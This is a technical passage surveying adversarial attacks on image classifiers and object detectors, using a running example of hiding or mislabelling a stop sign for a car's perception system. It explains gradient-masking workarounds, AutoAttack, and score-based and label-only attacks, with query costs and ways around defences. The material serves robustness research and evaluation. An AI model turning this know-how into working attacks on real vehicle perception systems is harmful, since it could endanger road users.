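| Mislabelling | Lowers the true class, raises the chosen class and keeps the box | The boxes that remain have the chosen label |
| Appearing | Raises the objectness and the chosen class | At least one false box is above the threshold |

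An attack that tries to mislabel a sign may only partly succeed, because detectors usually remove overlapping boxes separately for each class, a step known as non-maximum suppression. If one box on the sign changes to "speed limit" and another stays "stop sign", the detector may report both signs in the same place. An early method, dense adversary generation, deals with this by attacking all the candidate boxes together. It gives each candidate its own randomly chosen false label, then seeks a single perturbation that lowers the logit of the true class and raises that of the false class for every candidate (*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, 2017). It runs for up to 150 iterations when attacking a detector, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

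A more general approach is to reuse the detector's training loss, which already covers objectness, box position and class. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) runs PGD on this loss after replacing the correct answer. To hide every object, it uses an empty scene as the answer. To mislabel objects, it keeps the detector's original boxes but swaps the labels, for example from "stop sign" to "umbrella". To create false objects, it uses the detector's original output as the answer and increases the loss instead of reducing it.

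Chow and colleagues tested the method on YOLOv3 with PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, using ten steps and a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The detector's mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when it misses objects or reports false ones, started at 83.43. The score fell to 0.31 when the attack hid objects, 1.41 when it added false ones, and 1.73 or 4.58 when it mislabelled objects, depending on how the researchers chose the wrong class.

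These figures describe attacks on whole scenes. Someone attacking a car would more likely want to hide one stop sign, because a street with no detected objects could look like a fault. The same method can hide a single object if the attacker removes only that object's box and label from the false answer, as in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024). An attacker could also add a speed limit sign to the false answer at a chosen place. This would be closer to an appearing attack on a road than adding many random objects, as in Chow and colleagues' test.

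Chow and colleagues needed 0.37 seconds to compute a hiding attack for one picture on a desktop graphics card. In that time, a camera recording 30 frames a second would have taken 11 more frames. They also computed a universal perturbation, a single pattern meant to work on any picture, which took eight hours to prepare but just over a thousandth of a second to apply. It was weaker than the single-picture attack, leaving the same detector with a score of 14.16 and another detector, SSD512, with 46.17. They call the universal perturbation a black-box attack, although they computed it from the target detector's own gradients.

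Other attacks target parts of a detector that a classifier doesn't have. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, found that most published methods change the class confidence, but some change the position and size of the boxes. Jia and colleagues showed that shifting a vehicle's box to the side can mislead a tracker. The Daedalus attack reduces the overlap between boxes so that non-maximum suppression keeps hundreds of them. Some newer detectors, such as DETR, don't use non-maximum suppression, so the attack would need a different objective to work on them.

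### When the gradients are useless

Suppose a manufacturer tries to defend the three-sign classifier by multiplying every logit by 100. The logits for the clean stop sign become 400, 150 and 60. Every picture still gets the same label, so the model is exactly as easy to fool. But the probability of "yield" is now about exp(−250), which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks normally use, so the computer stores it as 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then also 0, so FGSM leaves the picture unchanged and PGD can't move from its starting point.

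Researchers call this gradient masking. Defensive distillation, a well-known case, trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, and it reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to larger inputs to the softmax function. After they scaled these inputs down and made two other small changes to a standard attack, it produced the label they wanted on 96.4 per cent of handwritten digits. Their attack on the gap between logits, which doesn't depend on the softmax, succeeded on every picture.

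Seven of the nine defences tested in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* failed, one of them only partly. All seven relied on making their gradients unusable, and the attack had to match the way each defence hid them.

Some defences process the picture with a function that has no useful derivative. Suppose the software rounds every pixel value to a multiple of 16 before classification. Values of 100 and 102 both become 96, so the derivative is 0, even though 105 would become 112. The attacker can run the model with the rounding in place but compute gradients as if the rounding returned its input unchanged, a method called backward pass differentiable approximation. Because the rounded picture is close to the original, the gradient is only slightly wrong and is good enough over many steps. Leaving the rounding out when running the model as well works much less well, or not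 at all.

Other defences change the picture at random before classifying it, so a single gradient reflects only one random outcome. The attacker averages the gradients over many outcomes, a technique called expectation over transformation, which also helps attacks on real signs work at different distances and in different lighting. If a defence runs the picture through a long chain of calculations that makes the gradient vanish or become enormous, the attacker can rewrite the problem in terms of another variable whose gradient avoids the chain.

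### AutoAttack

By 2020, so many defences had failed after publication that it was hard to tell which ones worked. Croce and Hein blamed badly chosen attack settings and masked gradients, and proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning.

Two of the four are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They start with steps of twice the budget and check their progress at fixed points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have increased the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step size and return to the best picture found so far. One version uses the cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio, whose simplest form is

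DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_1st − z_3rd),

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z_1st and z_3rd are the highest and third-highest logits. For the clean stop sign it is −2.5/3.4, or −0.74. If the manufacturer multiplies every logit by 100, it is −250/340, which is the same. The loss becomes positive when the label is wrong. AutoAttack uses a targeted version and tries the nine most likely wrong classes in turn.

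The third component, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth is the Square Attack, the random search that uses only the model's output probabilities. AutoAttack counts the model as fooled on a picture if any of the four attacks succeeds.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published defence papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. For the remaining model the two results differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used PGD from 180 starting points with 200 steps each. One defence kept 89.48 per cent accuracy against PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 0 per cent against PGD with the new loss used in AutoAttack.

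AutoAttack became the standard test largely because it takes little compute and has no settings that researchers can get wrong when testing a defence, so results from different papers are comparable. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, had used it to rank more than 120 models by 2022. Croce and Hein proposed it only as a minimum test that every new defence should pass.

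### Warning signs and adaptive attacks

An attacker with the model's gradients can do everything that an attacker without them can, so if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, the white-box attack must be weaker than it could be. In AutoAttack's results, one defence kept 32.34 per cent accuracy against the best gradient attack but only 20.44 per cent against the Square Attack, which is black-box. The defence's own paper had reported 52.4 per cent.

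When the Square Attack does better than the gradient attacks, this suggests that the gradient attacks are weak, but the model may still be robust. One model for recognising handwritten digits had a mathematically proven minimum accuracy of 93.32 per cent under attack. Its accuracy was 93.97 per cent under the Square Attack and 94.88 per cent under the best gradient attack. The gradient attacks had missed a few pictures, but the model was robust.

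*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists other signs of gradient masking. One is that a single-step attack beats an attack with many steps, and another is that random sampling finds errors that a gradient attack misses. Two more are that a larger budget does not make the attack more successful, and that an attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails. An unlimited attack should always succeed, because an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture into uniform grey.

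A defence can show none of these signs and still be weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences from leading conferences, although the original evaluations had included attempts at adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. No single method would have worked against all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this kind of test cannot be automated, so AutoAttack cannot replace it. This also makes good tests slow. Carlini and colleagues report that the researchers who examined the nine earlier defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

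AutoAttack also can't test a sign detector as it stands, because it tries to change one label per picture. There is no agreed substitute. Nguyen and colleagues found that studies of attacks on detectors used different models, datasets, measures of success and query limits, and that the code was often unavailable or incompatible. The confidence threshold and non-maximum suppression also complicate testing, because they delete boxes. A deleted box has no gradient in the final output, so an attack that starts from the final list of objects can't raise a false sign's confidence from 0.45 to a threshold of 0.50. Chow and colleagues avoid this problem by computing their loss on the candidate boxes, before the software deletes any of them.

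## Attacks that use the output probabilities

An attacker without the model's weights can estimate the gradient by changing the picture slightly, querying the model again and measuring how far the probabilities move. Early score-based attacks did this for a few pixel values at a time and needed hundreds of thousands of queries per picture. Later attacks either estimate the gradient from random patterns that cover the whole picture, or make random changes without estimating it and keep those that move the probabilities toward the attacker's goal. These attacks often succeed within one or two thousand queries.

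### One pixel value at a time

The simplest way to measure a derivative is a finite difference. For pixel value k, the attacker raises the value by a small amount h and queries the model, then lowers it by h and queries again:

g_k ≈ ( f(x + h·e_k) − f(x − h·e_k) ) / 2h.

Here f is the attacker's loss, computed from the probabilities, and e_k is 1 at value k and 0 everywhere else. The full gradient takes two queries per value, or 6,144 for a 32 × 32 colour picture and 301,056 for a 224 × 224 one. Comparing each changed picture with the original would halve the number of queries but give a less accurate estimate. At 20 queries a second, the gradient for the larger picture takes more than four hours, and 20 steps of PGD would take three and a half days.

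*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) bases its attack on this method. The attack uses the Carlini–Wagner loss, which needs logits, but the attacker sees only probabilities, so it takes their logarithms. Under softmax, log p_stop − log p_yield equals the gap between the two logits. For the clean stop sign, the gap is log(0.8965/0.0736), or about 2.5. An attacker who sees precise probabilities can therefore work out every gap between logits.

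ZOO saves queries by estimating only part of the gradient at each step. It picks 128 values at random, uses 256 queries to estimate their derivatives, changes those values and picks another 128. On large pictures it also searches for a 32 × 32 pattern, which it enlarges to cover the picture. Chen and colleagues tested this on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with 268,203 input values, allowing 1,500 steps per picture, or 384,000 queries, which took about 20 minutes. ZOO changed the label on 88.9 per cent of 150 pictures, compared with 100 per cent for the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack, and ZOO's changes were about three times as large.

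Targeted attacks need many more queries. In one test, Chen and colleagues chose a picture that the model labelled "bagel" with a probability of 97 per cent, and aimed for "grand piano", which initially had a probability of 0.0006 per cent. The attack first succeeded after 15,227 steps, or about 3.9 million queries.

### Random directions

Natural evolution strategies (NES), an older optimisation method, changes all the pixel values at once. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used it to estimate the gradient as

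ĝ = 1/(2Bσ) · Σ_b [ f(x + σu_b) − f(x − σu_b) ] · u_b.

Each u_b is a picture of random noise, σ sets the strength of the noise, and B is the number of noise pictures, or directions. For each one, the attacker queries the model once with the noise added to the original picture and once with it subtracted. The noise's weight in the sum is positive if adding it raises the probability of the target class and negative if adding it lowers that probability, and a larger change gives a larger weight. The estimate takes 2B queries, however many pixels the picture has.

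Ilyas and colleagues then ran PGD, using the estimate in place of the true gradient. They attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 pictures, with a randomly chosen target label for each and a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. The attack succeeded on 99.2 per cent of the pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries. Measuring one full gradient of this network by finite differences would take 536,406 queries.

### How good the estimate is

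The usual measure of an estimated gradient is its cosine with the true one, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the true gradient has length 1. On average, the estimate contains the true gradient in full, plus noise from the random directions. The noise spreads over all d dimensions, and its squared length is about d/B. The whole estimate therefore has a length of about √(1 + d/B), and the cosine is

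1/√(1 + d/B) = √( B/(B + d) ).

| Directions (B) | Queries | Cosine, 32 × 32 picture (d = 3,072) | Cosine, 224 × 224 picture (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.18 | 0.026 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

A cosine of 0.18 corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees, so the estimate is nearly perpendicular to the true direction. But a single random direction would typically have a cosine of only 0.018.

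In the linear example from the discussion of FGSM, where every weight has the same size, an estimate with a cosine of 0.18 gets about 57 per cent of the signs right, so the right signs outnumber the wrong ones by 14 per cent of the total. A full step of 8/255 reduces the gap between "stop" and "yield" by about 0.4, while random signs would reduce it by 0.05. If the attacker takes many small steps with a new estimate each time, the errors partly cancel because they differ from step to step, and the correct part adds up.

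This saves queries when the budget allows a much larger change in the gap than the attacker needs. In a 64 × 64 picture with the same weights, a perfect attack would move the gap by 11.6, and the attacker needs only 2.5. The attacker therefore has to get only 61 per cent of the signs right, which takes about 925 directions, or 1,850 queries, compared with 24,576 for finite differences. In the 32 × 32 picture, a perfect attack moves the gap by only 2.9, so 93 per cent of the signs must be right. That would take about 13,700 queries, more than twice as many as finite differences.

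Attacks on real networks that classify large pictures usually don't need an accurate gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, took the true gradients of ImageNet pictures, kept a randomly chosen 20 per cent of the signs and replaced the rest with random ones. About half of the random signs are right by chance, so roughly 60 per cent of all the signs were right. A single FGSM step with these signs still fooled the classifier on more than 60 per cent of the pictures.

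### Reusing earlier estimates

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry also proved that NES is close to the best possible method for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. To do better, the attacker has to use prior knowledge, and they identified two kinds. First, the gradient changes slowly during an attack, with a cosine of about 0.9 between the gradients at consecutive steps. Second, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar derivatives, so the attacker can estimate one value for each tile of pixels. Tiles of 4 × 4 pixels reduce the unknowns in a 224 × 224 picture from 150,528 to 9,408. For 100 directions, the formula then gives a cosine of 0.10 instead of 0.026, although this is the cosine with the tiled gradient, which differs somewhat from the true one.

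They combined the two ideas in an attack based on bandit optimisation, a family of methods for learning from the results of one's own choices. The attacker keeps a running guess of the gradient. In each round, the attacker tests two slightly different versions of the guess with one query each, shifts the guess towards the better version, and changes the picture slightly in the direction of the updated guess. This keeps information from earlier rounds, which NES discards.

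With a limit of 10,000 queries per picture, NES failed on 22.2 per cent of pictures and the bandit attack failed on 4.6 per cent. On the pictures where NES succeeded, it needed 1,735 queries on average and the bandit attack needed 703.

### Searching without a gradient

SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack) changes an image one value at a time, without estimating a gradient. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who picks one colour value of one pixel at random and raises it by 0.2, or 51 brightness steps. If the probability of the correct class falls, the attacker keeps the change. Otherwise the attacker tries lowering the original value by the same amount, and leaves it unchanged if that doesn't help either. Each attempt takes one or two queries, and the average was 1.4 to 1.5. The attack never returns to the same value, so the L2 size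 of the total change after T accepted changes is 0.2 × √T, or 4.0 after 400 changes.

The attacker can also add smooth wave patterns that cover the whole picture. In a test on a ResNet-50 classifier, either adding or subtracting the pattern lowered the probability of the correct class for 98 per cent of these patterns, compared with 73 per cent of single pixel values. The average number of queries for an untargeted attack fell from 1,665 to 1,283. But a search limited to smooth patterns can miss changes that would fool the model. In targeted attacks, it failed on about 2.5 per cent of pictures even after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on all of them.

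Guo and colleagues also attacked Google's commercial image-labelling service, which returned only a short list of labels with scores. They tried to remove the top three labels from each of 50 pictures, and succeeded on 70 per cent of the pictures within 5,000 queries each. Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries, so the attack cost at most $7.50 per picture.

The Square Attack, which is also part of AutoAttack, changes larger areas at a time. With a budget of 8/255, it starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it randomly raises or lowers each of red, green and blue by 8 brightness steps. It then picks a square at a random position and gives all its pixels the same new change, again 8 steps up or down in each colour. It keeps the new change if the gap between the correct class and its nearest rival shrinks, and otherwise undoes it. It repeats this with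 smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

Apart from very dark or very bright pixels, every value that Square Attack changes ends up at the edge of the budget, as after an FGSM step. Square shapes are also particularly effective against convolutional networks, according to the survey *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021). On ImageNet, the attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier attack with a per-pixel limit, according to *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019).

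### Query counts since 2017

| Attack on an ImageNet classifier | Goal | Queries per picture | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO (2017) | Any wrong label | Up to 384,000 | 88.9% |
| NES (2018) | Chosen label | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% |
| Bandits (2018) | Any wrong label | 1,117 (average) | 95.4% |
| SimBA (2019) | Any wrong label | 1,665 (average) | 98.6% |
| SimBA with smooth patterns (2019) | Any wrong label | 1,283 (average) | 97.8% |

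The rows are not directly comparable because the researchers used different networks and different limits on how much a picture could be changed. When Guo and colleagues ran the bandit attack with its default settings, it needed 5,251 queries on average and succeeded on only 80.5 per cent of pictures.

The attacks in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) use 360 or 720 queries per picture. They make their changes inside an image generator, which redraws the picture, so their query counts aren't directly comparable with those of attacks that have a pixel budget. The generator can also hinder the attack. In a small test on artificial data, an attack that estimated the gradient from 8 queries per step succeeded in only 10 of 100 runs, because each step of the generator pulled the sample back towards its original class. Zheng, Yan and colleagues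 (2023) found in *BlackboxBench* that surrogate models reduce the number of queries, as Suya and colleagues also found.

At 20 pictures a second, 720 queries take 36 seconds, though the same kind of search on a real sign is far slower.

### Detectors and the confidence threshold

An attack on a detector can use the confidence of each box in place of the class probability. To hide a stop sign, the attacker can run SimBA or the Square Attack and keep any change that lowers the highest "stop sign" confidence among the boxes on the sign. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) includes SimBA among its attacks on driving perception.

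This score can understate the attacker's progress. Suppose two boxes cover the sign, one with a confidence of 0.90 and the other with 0.88. Non-maximum suppression removes the weaker box, so the attacker sees only 0.90. If a change to the picture cuts the stronger box's confidence to 0.30, non-maximum suppression keeps the other box instead, and the score the attacker sees falls only to 0.88.

*Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (2022), which claims to be the first query-based attack on detectors, names this as one of two main difficulties. The other is the number of candidate boxes, which is much larger than the number of outputs an attacker has to change in a classifier. Its solution is to change several rectangles of the picture in parallel. *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (2022) uses prior knowledge about the gradients of detectors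 to make the search more efficient.

An attacker can also first find the pixels that matter most and attack only those. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) searches for a minimal set of pixels that is enough to cause the detection. Combining this method with the Square Attack reduced the share of the picture changed from 0.987 to 0.072, with a similar success rate. The method also works with only the box and its label, but with the model's confidence it can make other black-box attacks smaller and harder to see.

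An attacker trying to hide a sign can't tell how well the attack has worked once the last box falls below the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the sign disappears from the output whether its confidence is 0.49 or 0.05. At 0.49, a slight change in the light could bring it back in the next frame. A white-box attacker could keep going until the confidence was very low, but this attacker no longer has a score to reduce. They could photograph the altered sign from many distances and count how often the detector finds it, but that takes many more queries.

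In an appearing attack, the attacker has no score at the start. Ilyas and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in their work on NES, where the attacker saw only the top label and its probability. They began with a picture of the target class, whose probability was therefore visible, and gradually brought it closer to the picture they wanted to attack while keeping the target class in the output. Someone attacking a detector could start with a picture of a real 80 km/h sign and change it step by step into something a driver would overlook, while keeping its confidence above the threshold.

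### Withholding, rounding and perturbing the probabilities

A manufacturer can make these attacks more expensive by releasing less information. Ilyas and colleagues measured the effect on one network with the same budget and randomly chosen target labels:

| What the attacker sees | Median queries | Success rate | Time at 20 queries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 11,550 | 99.2% | 10 minutes |
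| The top label and its probability | 49,624 | 93.6% | 41 minutes |
| The top label only | 2.7 million | 90% | 37.5 hours |

Withholding all the probabilities increased the number of queries needed more than 200-fold. But the label-only method was an early one, and even with it, an attacker with the car's computer on a workbench would need only a day and a half.

Rounding the probabilities to two decimals would hide the changes that the NES attack measures. Its noise had a strength of 0.001, which in the 32 × 32 linear example typically moves the probability of "stop" by about 0.0001. To see a change, the attacker would need noise roughly 80 times stronger. Such noise is allowed because only the final picture has to stay within the budget, but a real network's output is not linear over that distance, so the estimate gets worse. Rounding hides less as the attack progresses, because the same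 noise moves the probability more than three times as far when "stop" and "yield" are nearly tied. Rounded probabilities usually still reveal the label, so the attacker is no worse off than one who sees only the label.

If the model is very confident, rounding hides almost all changes in its probabilities. If the manufacturer multiplies the logits by 100, as in the example of gradient masking, the rounded probabilities stay at 1 and 0 until the top two classes are almost tied. The Square Attack needs no gradient, but even it can't tell which changes to the image help unless it can read the logits.

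Other defences change the probabilities on purpose, such as *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which is designed to stop score-based attacks. Suppose a defence of this type multiplies all the logits by a new random factor for each query. The clean stop sign has a probability of 0.87 with a factor of 0.9, and 0.92 with a factor of 1.1. The attacker can't tell whether a change from 0.90 to 0.89 came from the altered picture or from the random factor. The label stays the same, so the model is as accurate as before.

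An attacker who knows about the defence can cancel the factor by taking the logarithms of the probabilities and dividing the gap between "stop" and "yield" by the gap between "stop" and "80 km/h". The result is 2.5/3.4 for any factor, for the same reason that AutoAttack's difference of logits ratio is unaffected by scaling. The attacker needs at least three precise probabilities, so the defence would work better if the manufacturer also rounded them or released fewer. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) is aimed at attackers who adapt to the defence.

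Researchers often judge these defences by whether an attack finds an error within a set number of queries, as in *Dashed Line Defense*. A model can pass this test and still make errors within the perturbation budget, because the defence only makes them harder to find. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) also limits the attacker's queries, and describes score-based attacks as generally stronger than label-only ones and harder to defend against.

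A car's planning software needs accurate confidences, so a manufacturer would probably round or perturb only the values that leave the vehicle, for example through a debug interface. This defence wouldn't change the labels the model gives, so a sticker that already fooled the model would still fool it. An attacker who had copied the weights from their own car wouldn't need the interface.

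## Attacks that use only the predicted label

An attacker who sees only the model's top class learns nothing from small changes to a clean picture, and random changes are very unlikely to switch the label. In the linear example used for FGSM, a random pattern at the full budget typically closes only about a fiftieth of the gap between the "stop" and "yield" scores.

Label-only attacks start from a picture that the model already misclassifies and change it step by step to look more like the original while keeping the wrong label. For an untargeted attack on a stop sign, the starting picture can be a photograph of a yield sign, or the stop sign under heavy noise. For a targeted attack, it can be a photograph of an 80 km/h sign, if that is the label the attacker wants. The attack succeeds if the final picture is close enough to the clean picture of the stop sign.

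### HopSkipJump step by step

Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright published HopSkipJump in 2020, and researchers still use it as a standard comparison for later attacks. The attack repeatedly searches for the boundary between the right and the wrong label, estimates the direction that leads away from the right label, and takes a step in that direction.

The search starts with pictures of the clean stop sign and the yield sign. The attacker blends them half and half and queries the model. If the label is "yield", the boundary lies between the blend and the clean picture, and if it is "stop", the boundary lies between the blend and the yield sign. Each query halves the stretch that contains the boundary, so ten queries narrow it to 1/1,024 of its original length.

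This precision matters for the next operation. Suppose the gap between the logits falls evenly from 2.5 at the stop sign to −2.5 at the yield sign. After ten queries, the blend's gap is within 0.005 of zero. In the linear example, random noise of about one brightness step per pixel value typically moves the gap by 0.0065, which is often enough to change the label. After only five queries, the gap could be as large as 0.16, and the same noise would usually leave every label unchanged.

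The attacker now adds many different noise patterns to the boundary picture and reads one label for each. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, write the estimate as

v = (1/B) · Σ_b φ(x_t + δu_b) · u_b.

Here x_t is the boundary picture, u_b is a noise pattern, δ is its strength and B is the number of patterns. φ is +1 if the model gives a wrong label and −1 if it still gives the right one. The sum of the patterns, each multiplied by its φ, tends to point into the wrong-label region. If the boundary picture lies slightly inside that region, most values of φ are +1, so HopSkipJump subtracts their average before summing to make the estimate less noisy.

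HopSkipJump then moves the picture along v. The first step is as long as the picture's distance from the original, and later steps are smaller fractions of the current distance. If the model labels the new picture correctly, the attacker halves the step and tries again. Once the label is wrong, a new binary search back towards the original usually reaches the boundary at a closer point than before.

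In the linear example, the boundary is flat and its nearest point is at an L2 distance of 1.50 from the clean picture. Along any other direction, the distance to the boundary is 1.50 divided by the cosine between that direction and the shortest one. If the first boundary picture is at a distance of 15, its cosine is 0.1. If each round's estimated direction has a cosine of 0.14 and the errors are otherwise random, the distance falls to about 8.9 after one round, 6.9 after two and 5.9 after three. After ten rounds of 100 labels each, or about 1,100 queries in total, it is about 3.6, still more than twice the shortest distance. HopSkipJump uses more labels in later rounds, so it would get somewhat closer with somewhat more queries.

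### How much information the label loses

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, give a formula for the accuracy of a direction estimated from labels. If the B noise patterns are at right angles to each other and the picture has d values, the average squared cosine with the true direction is

(1/d) · ( (2/π)(B − 1) + 1 ).

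For 100 labels and a 32 × 32 colour picture, this gives a cosine of about 0.14, compared with 0.18 for an estimate from the probabilities with the same number of patterns. The factor 2/π appears because a label shows whether a pattern helped but not by how much. Using π/2 times as many patterns makes up the loss, so 157 labels are as good as 100 measured changes in probability. NES, the score-based method, uses two queries for each pattern, so 200 queries give it a cosine of 0.18, slightly less than the 0.20 from 200 labels.

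A predicted label is nearly as useful as a probability only at the decision boundary. A score-based attacker can start from the clean picture and stop as soon as the label changes, but a label-only attacker has to find the boundary from a picture far from the clean one, then find it again after every step. The binary searches take only about ten queries a round, and Salmani and colleagues note that attacks of this type spend most of their queries on estimating directions. The total number of queries is high because the attack needs many rounds to bring the picture back close to the clean one.

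### Random walks, rays and circles

The Boundary Attack, which Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge introduced in 2017, also follows the boundary, but it uses random steps instead of estimating a direction. It takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original picture, then a small step towards the original, and keeps the result if the label is still wrong. According to Salmani and colleagues, it needed more than 100,000 queries per picture to find minimal changes reliably on ImageNet, and later attacks cut this by a factor of ten to a thousand.

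The Boundary Attack is slow because it makes little use of the labels from earlier queries, and good directions are rare among random ones. For a 32 × 32 colour picture, only about one random pattern in 67 million has a cosine of 0.1 or more with the best direction. HopSkipJump reaches a cosine of 0.14 by adding up 100 patterns that are each almost useless alone.

Ray search turns the labels into a number that the attacker can minimise. For any direction θ, let f(θ) be the distance from the clean picture to the first wrong label in that direction. The attacker can measure f(θ) by binary search, so OPT, an attack by Minhao Cheng and colleagues, estimates the gradient of f by finite differences, like a score-based attack. But each value of f takes a separate binary search, so with 200 directions per estimate and ten queries per search, a single gradient would take 2,000 queries.

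Sign-OPT, from the same group, needs one query per direction. The attacker changes θ slightly and queries the picture at the old distance f(θ) along the new direction. If the label is wrong, the boundary is no farther away in the new direction, so the change was good. If the label is right, the boundary is farther away. The attacker combines the 200 signs much as in HopSkipJump, so the attack again gains speed but loses some accuracy.

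Geometric attacks rely on the decision boundary being nearly flat close to the clean picture. GeoDA estimates the direction at right angles to the boundary and follows it from the clean picture. SurFree and CGBA search along an arc instead of a straight line. The arc is part of a circle whose diameter runs from the clean picture to the current boundary picture. If the boundary is a straight line in the plane of the circle, its closest point to the clean picture forms a right angle with the two ends of the diameter, so by Thales' theorem it lies on the circle. A binary search along the arc then finds that point. SurFree picks the plane at random, and CGBA uses predicted labels to choose a better one.

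### Accelerated ray search

Xu and colleagues tried to speed up ray search without improving the gradient estimates. Their attack, ARS-OPT, accumulates momentum from earlier steps and estimates the gradient slightly ahead of the current point, in the direction of that momentum. They proved that after T steps, the distance found by an idealised version exceeds the best distance by at most an amount proportional to 1/T², compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that f is smooth and convex, which is not guaranteed for a neural network.

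They tested the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with several networks. The table gives the average L2 distance from the original for Inception-v4, which takes pictures of 299 × 299 pixels. At this size, a distance of 16 corresponds to a typical change of 8 brightness steps per value.

| Attack | Any wrong label, 2,000 queries | Any wrong label, 10,000 queries | Chosen label, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
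| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 19.52 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 16.28 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 12.69 |
| GeoDA | 20.12 | 9.69 | – |
| SurFree | 38.48 | 13.82 | 23.15 |
| CGBA-H, coarse patterns | 15.12 | 4.10 | 11.56 |
| QEBA, coarse patterns | 16.54 | 3.66 | 9.25 |
| ARS-OPT, coarse patterns | 25.02 | 3.92 | 7.38 |
| ARS-OPT with two surrogate models | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.32 |

Acceleration helped most in targeted attacks. For untargeted attacks, ARS-OPT did slightly worse than Sign-OPT on this network at 10,000 queries but better on a Swin Transformer (7.21 against 9.90). Restricting the noise to coarse patterns made a larger difference. Xu and colleagues drew the noise from a space of 56 × 56 pixels, which reduced the number of values from 268,203 to 9,408. By their formula, this raises the cosine for 100 labels from about 0.015 to 0.08, measured against the part of the true direction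 that coarse patterns can represent.

Surrogate models gave the lowest distances for untargeted attacks. For targeted attacks, the version with coarse patterns and no surrogate was best at 20,000 queries, which take about 17 minutes at 20 queries a second.

### Untargeted attacks with a few dozen queries

A per-pixel budget allows a simpler search. FGSM and PGD tend to push each pixel value to the edge of the budget, so the attacker needs to choose only whether to raise or lower each value. RayS (2020), by Jinghui Chen and Quanquan Gu, starts by raising every value and uses binary search to measure the distance to the boundary. It then reverses the direction of the changes in one half of the picture, then the other, and keeps a reversal if the boundary gets closer. It repeats this with quarters, eighths and smaller pieces.

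A later attack, ADBA, saves queries by comparing two flips without finding the exact distance for each. It tests both at the smallest distance found so far, and if only one gives a wrong label, it keeps that one. If both do, it shrinks the distance until one no longer does.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves the starting pattern instead. Its attack, DPAttack, divides the clean picture into small blocks and splits each block into coarse and fine wave patterns. It measures how much each wave pattern varies from block to block, adds random noise in the same proportions, and keeps only the sign of the change at each pixel value, all without querying the model. On a ResNet-50 network, the average distance from the clean picture to the boundary along this pattern was 0.078, or about 20 brightness steps, compared with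 0.354 for ADBA's starting pattern and 0.518 for RayS's.

Liu and colleagues justify the pattern by reporting that networks tend to be more sensitive to the wave patterns that vary more in natural pictures. This correlation was strong in all three colour channels of a vision transformer, but for ResNet-50 it was close to zero in the brightness channel, which they describe as the most sensitive. The pattern still worked well on ResNet-50, so the correlation probably doesn't fully explain why it works.

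After initialization, DPAttack flips whole runs of neighbouring values with the same sign, to avoid splitting them as RayS does with its fixed halves and quarters. The table shows the share of 200 ImageNet images on which each attack changed ResNet-50's label with a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255).

| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
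| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 89.5% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 93.5% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 97.5% |

HopSkipJump does badly here even though it reaches small L2 distances in other tests. A limit on how much each pixel value can change favors attacks that change every value by the same amount.

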